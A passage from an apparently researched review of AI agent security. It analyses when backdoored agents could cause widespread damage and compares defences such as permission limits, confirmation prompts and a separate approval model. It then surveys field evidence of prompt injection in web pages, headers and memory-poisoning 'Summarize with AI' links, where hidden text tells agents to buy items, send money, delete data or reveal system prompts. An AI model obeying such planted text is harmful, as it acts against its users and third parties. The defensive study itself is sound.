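$\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". The malicious rule must be present ($I$), stay dormant until needed ($D$) and be triggered ($T$). The agent must have the authority to act ($A$) and a valuable target within reach ($W$), and containment and recovery must fail ($U$).

The part in square brackets describes three routes to many agents. A popular model or add-on may carry the rule ($R_I$), or the attacker may write it into the agents' memory or settings after release ($R_S$). On both routes, the trigger must then reach many agents ($R_T$). On the third route, infected agents pass the attack to one another ($R_P$).

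Removing any one of the first six conditions blocks every route. If the deployer can't do that, it has to block either both $R_T$ and $R_P$, or all three of $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$. Scanning models before installation addresses only $R_I$, so an attacker could still poison the agents' memory later. Filtering incoming messages may reduce $R_T$, but agents could still infect each other.

The first three conditions are hard to rule out because the defender must recognise a hidden rule or its trigger. Software outside the model can limit the other three. An authorisation service can refuse bulk deletions, and write protection can stop the agent from altering important files. Offline backups don't prevent a deletion, but they can make it possible to restore the files.

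Matsuoka argues this logically from assumed conditions and did not measure how well the controls work. The argument holds only if the outside software checks every action and the agent cannot change that software. Written instructions to the model are much weaker. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which a malicious message spread between agents built on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, whereas isolating each agent in a temporary sandbox reduced the number of full infection chains to zero.

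Limiting what an agent is allowed to do can stop an attack wherever the trigger appears. If the agents had been able to upload files only to approved addresses, Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models could not have sent credentials to the attacker's address, whether the trigger was a date, a word or a web page. However, someone has to maintain the list of approved addresses, and legitimate uploads to a new address fail until that person approves it.

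Stricter limits reduce the useful work an agent can do. In Matsuoka's comparison of four set-ups, a chat model without tools cannot delete anything, but it also cannot do an agent's work. An isolated agent with a disposable workspace can still destroy the workspace's contents, and it cannot exchange messages with other agents or reach outside services. A connected group of agents can keep more of its functions if separate software checks its messages and memory entries, but the deployer has to build and run those checks.

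Limiting an agent's permissions helps least when the harmful action is part of its job. A shopping agent must be able to buy shoes, so it can also buy the shoes an attacker wants it to buy. A spending limit would cap the loss from each order but would not prevent a biased choice.

Asking the user to confirm consequential actions can stop an unwanted deletion or payment. The request must show the actual tool call, because a poisoned agent's summary may omit it. Frequent requests also tire users. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users may review every call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps giving good results. If every call flagged by Pallakonda and colleagues' small classifier needed approval, users would have to review about one harmless call in six. Confirmation also does little to stop an attack that leads to a plausible purchase, since a customer who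 asked for sneakers will probably accept a pair of Adidas.

Another control keeps untrusted content away from the component that approves actions. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read web pages and emails but sends each proposed tool call to a second model that never sees the text of those pages and emails. This model receives the deployer's rules, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls. It checks whether the rules allow the tool, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match.

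Ying and colleagues tested seven kinds of handwritten prompt injection against an agent based on GPT-4o. When the injection was in the user's message, attacks succeeded 83% to 97% of the time without the defence and never with it. When the injection was in the environment, the defence cut the most effective attack's success rate from 45% to 0.7%, and no attack succeeded more than 1.7% of the time with the defence.

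Defending against the two routes depended on different checks. Without the check against the deployer's rules, 39% of attacks through the user's message succeeded, and without the check against the user's request, 13% of attacks through the environment did. This fits the different goals of malicious users and attackers who inject instructions. The tests did not include backdoors. The second model might stop a poisoned agent from deleting files, but it would have no obvious reason to reject the purchase of a pair of sneakers that matches the request.

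The defence made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long. The agent's completion rate on these tasks fell from 94% to 91% in the direct injection tests and stayed at 85% in the indirect injection tests. These drawbacks are small partly because the agent can revise a rejected call once. When Ying and colleagues blocked rejected calls without allowing a revision, the agent completed none of the legitimate tasks under direct attack and 13% under indirect attack, compared with 86% and 67% when it could revise them.

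## Field reports: what has been found on the web and in deployed agents

Researchers and competition entrants staged almost all the attacks described so far. Field reports cover attempts outside any test, and most concern instructions hidden on public web pages. Readers can easily confuse four claims: that an instruction exists, that an agent read it, that the agent obeyed it, and that it caused harm.

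Suppose a seller hides a line in a web page telling shopping agents to order a certain shoe. A copy of the page proves that the instruction exists. An investigator needs the web server's log to learn whether an agent fetched the page. The agent's log shows whether it ordered the shoe, and perhaps only the customer knows that the order was unwanted.

News coverage often reports that injected instructions worked when researchers had shown only that they existed. AI News (2026) cited Google's researchers when it wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google had searched an archive of web pages and had not examined any agents. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, Freestone (2026) wrote that attackers were executing such attacks against production AI systems, which Google's results support only if "executing" means attempting.

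### Three searches of the public web

The three largest searches used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Google's results and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* both came out in April 2026. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, looked only at headers, fields that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. An agent may still read them if its browsing tool passes them on.

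| | Google | *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Andrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | Several snapshots between November 2025 and February 2026 | 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts, October 2025 | 217 million responses, September 2026 |
| **Part searched** | Pages | Pages and headers | Headers |
| **Method** | Common attack phrases, then Gemini, then human review | 3,963 attack phrases, then review by two people | AI-related keywords, then sorting by purpose |
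| **Injections found** | No total published | 12,075, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts | 30 sites |

In the academic study, about 8 pages in a million contained an injection, and about one host in 87,000 had at least one such page. Agents do not visit pages at random, so these averages are a poor guide to the risk for any particular agent. Injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular sites and most common among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among more popular sites.

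The true numbers must be higher, because the study searched for explicit phrases. That search would miss most injections in other languages or in images, and any that contain a false claim instead of an instruction.

The researchers also searched two catalogues of internet-connected servers for the same phrases, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The larger total does not help estimate how common injections are, because these searches returned only matching pages. The host count can also mislead, because one template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Half of the affected hosts may therefore trace back to one person or one piece of software.

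Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether that was a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. An increase is plausible, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Many injections stay in place for a long time. The academic study checked Internet Archive copies of its affected pages and found an injection in 93% of the copies from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. But when the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, some because a listing had expired.

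### Who hides instructions, and why

Most of these texts are pranks or protests against automated readers. Google found pages with instructions for assistants to change their tone, promote a business or keep away. One page lured them to a second page that never finished loading. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

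The academic study sorted its 15,387 injections by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Produce useless output, such as random numbers | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
| Reveal the system prompt or secrets | 13 |

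Headers show a similar pattern. Andrews found 30 sites attempting injection, but on 22 of them the attempt was a prank. Another 7,271 sites used headers to point AI systems to other resources, such as a file describing the site. A week later, Andrews's company, Signals Corps, published a scan of such files that found injection attempts on only two of 113,457 sites.

The number of injections is therefore much larger than the number of people with malicious intent, because it includes cases such as someone adding "do not reuse this biography" to a personal page. The agent still faces the same technical problem, since the text is an instruction to abandon its user's task.

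In the academic study of Common Crawl, site operators supplied 81% of the injections found. People who post content such as job advertisements on someone else's platform supplied 18%, and visitors supplied 2% through comments. Anyone can leave a comment, so easy access alone does not make an attack common. Comments may also be underrepresented, because Common Crawl contains little social media and platforms may delete suspicious text.

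### Case reports from security companies

Security companies publish individual cases, often with more detail than a web crawl can provide. They also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to choose alarming examples.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes twelve cases. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filters. In one case, which closely resembles the shopping example, a page about running shoes contains off-screen text that tells an agent to buy a pair for $45. Other pages try to make an agent donate money, buy a subscription or send $5,000 to the attacker. Unit 42 does not report that any agent paid.

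The most elaborate case is an advertisement for "military glasses" with fake comments and a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that check advertisements before publication. Unit 42 calls it the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks work. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. Destroying data accounted for 14.2% of the attacker aims in Unit 42's monitoring data, compared with about 1% for harmful commands of all kinds in the academic study. Unit 42 does not give the number of pages behind its percentages, and its data may contain a higher share of malicious sites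 than a general crawl.

About 88% of the injections in the academic study were invisible to people, mainly because they were in headers and other parts of a page that aren't displayed. In Unit 42's data, by contrast, the most common form was visible plain text, at 37.8%, and a detector that looks only for hidden text would miss it.

In April 2026, Forcepoint, another security company, reported ten injections on live websites (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. At least one website in a threat database's list of Forcepoint's finds also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding the companies' totals would count at least one case twice.

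Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint takes the reuse of templates across websites as a sign of organised tools. This is weak evidence, because pranksters reuse templates too. In the academic study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and the researchers found no proof of coordination.

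Later reports point to more deliberate fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Tool development is better evidence of criminal interest than a prank is, but tools still in development have not yet harmed anyone.

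### Whether agents obey what is on these pages

A crawl doesn't show how agents respond to the injections it finds, so some researchers have tested injections from the web on models. The academic study selected 100 different injections, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

The rate varied with the page format. It was 3.9% when the models received plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The lower rate does not mean that raw responses are safe, because in about a quarter of those runs the page was too long for the model to produce a usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

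These models only summarised pages and had no tools, so the study does not show how often an agent would have made a purchase. The injections were also mostly crude, and probably few had been tested as thoroughly as competition entries. A low success rate for today's pranks is therefore little evidence that models would resist a more refined injection.

Andrews tested headers on three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models found the planted instructions but did not act on them by default. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, in effect giving the site the user's authority, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs.

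Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* (June 2026) tested twelve deployed assistants by giving each the address of a page about earbuds and asking what a buyer should know. Each assistant received a different secret address, so the server's log showed which ones had fetched the page. One assistant obeyed the instruction hidden in the page, and three warned the user about it. This method separates fetching from obeying better than a crawl can, but one page and one question are too few to give a reliable rate for any product.

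The table shows how far the evidence from each report goes.

| Report | Instruction exists | An agent read it | The agent obeyed | Someone suffered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Yes | Models in a test | 1.6% of test runs | Not examined |
| Andrews | Yes | Agents in a test | In a test, when the user deferred to the site | Not examined |
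| Unit 42 | Yes | Not shown | No confirmed case against ad checkers | Not shown |
| Search Engine World | Placed by the testers | Live products fetched the page | One of twelve | No, the test was staged |

Web crawls cannot detect harm, and a customer who receives the wrong shoes may never suspect that the page caused the mistake, so the empty right-hand side does not mean that harm is rare.

### What public crawls cannot reach

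Public crawls miss email, private documents and anything behind a login, where an assistant handles its user's most sensitive business. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, describes white text on a white background in a US court filing. A lawyer's AI assistant might read such a document, but a public crawl would not normally find it.

As with the scanners discussed earlier, a website may show crawlers a different page from the one it shows agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. An attacker could classify visitors in the same way, though these sites were not necessarily doing anything wrong.

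### Links that fill in the user's message

Email providers can see some attacks that crawls miss. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence an assistant's memory. The companies were real businesses in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

The attack usually starts with a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on a company's website. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later.

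In this case, a stranger's text arrives as the user's message, which is the exception described earlier. Website owners can easily add such buttons with free software.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether anyone received worse advice. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer work. The attempts are worth taking seriously because the experiments on stored memory described above show that false notes can influence later actions, but those experiments do not show that these prompts succeeded.

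The links leave better evidence than a spoken recommendation or a copied prompt would, because the web address contains the whole message. An employer can search its email and chat logs for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted", though this would miss a prompt that uses different words. If it also records clicks, it can find the people affected and ask them to check their assistant's memory. Microsoft sells software that performs these searches, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

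### Misuse by account holders

When users attack an agent through their own accounts, the evidence is in the deployer's logs, and the public usually learns of the attack only if the deployer publishes it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security company. The agent followed their instructions, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded, harming third parties.

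Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an attack in which the author had an account but the text reached an AI system as content. Customers can run their own programs on Cloudflare's Workers platform. In March 2026, the company's threat team found a script on the platform with thousands of lines, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. The script was part of a wave of uploads meant to route internet traffic through the platform. Under the definitions used here, this is an environment-side attack, but Cloudflare could trace it to an account as easily as it could trace a malicious user message.

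Companies have good reasons not to publish everything in their logs. The conversations are private, details can help other attackers, and an investigation may still be under way. They also have a self-interested reason to leave out attacks they failed to stop, since reporting the ones they stopped is better publicity, and they cannot report attacks that nobody noticed.

Published cases of misuse can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because outsiders do not know how many accounts the company examined or how many incidents it left out. In contrast, anyone with enough computing power can repeat a search of Common Crawl. Thousands of web injections have been published and far fewer cases of misuse, but this difference reflects who can see the evidence and does not show that attacks through web pages are more common.

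### Backdoored agents in the field

There is even less public evidence on planted backdoors. Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that covered the whole path from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents.

The finding is narrow because a single incident must meet every condition in Matsuoka's scenario to count. A poisoned shopping agent that favoured one brand would not count, nor would one that leaked a single customer's password. The finding also does not cover incidents that happened after the cut-off date or that victims kept secret.

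Matsuoka lists real incidents in which parts of the path occurred separately: attackers misused trusted distribution channels, malicious software spread from package to package, and harmful changes to an agent's stored state persisted. Matsuoka does not count them together as a confirmed attack, because each incident is evidence only for the step it contains, and steps that work separately may fail when combined.

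Malicious add-ons are one of the simpler ways for an attacker to get the earlier access that a backdoor requires. Andrews's company reports that ClawHub, a site where people share add-ons for agents, began blocking releases it judged malicious after a malware campaign called ClawHavoc. A malicious add-on may contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone installs it, rather than a backdoor that waits for a trigger. Matsuoka makes the same distinction for model files, which can carry harmful code even when the model itself has learned nothing malicious.

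The memory prompts that Microsoft found are closer to a backdoor in Matsuoka's broad sense, because a stored note would have no effect until the user asked a related question. These were actual attempts by companies, but no effect has been confirmed.

Investigators also have few chances to notice a successful backdoor in a model's weights. They might discover a destructive one when files disappear, but if a backdoor only steers purchases, nobody has a reason to inspect the weights.
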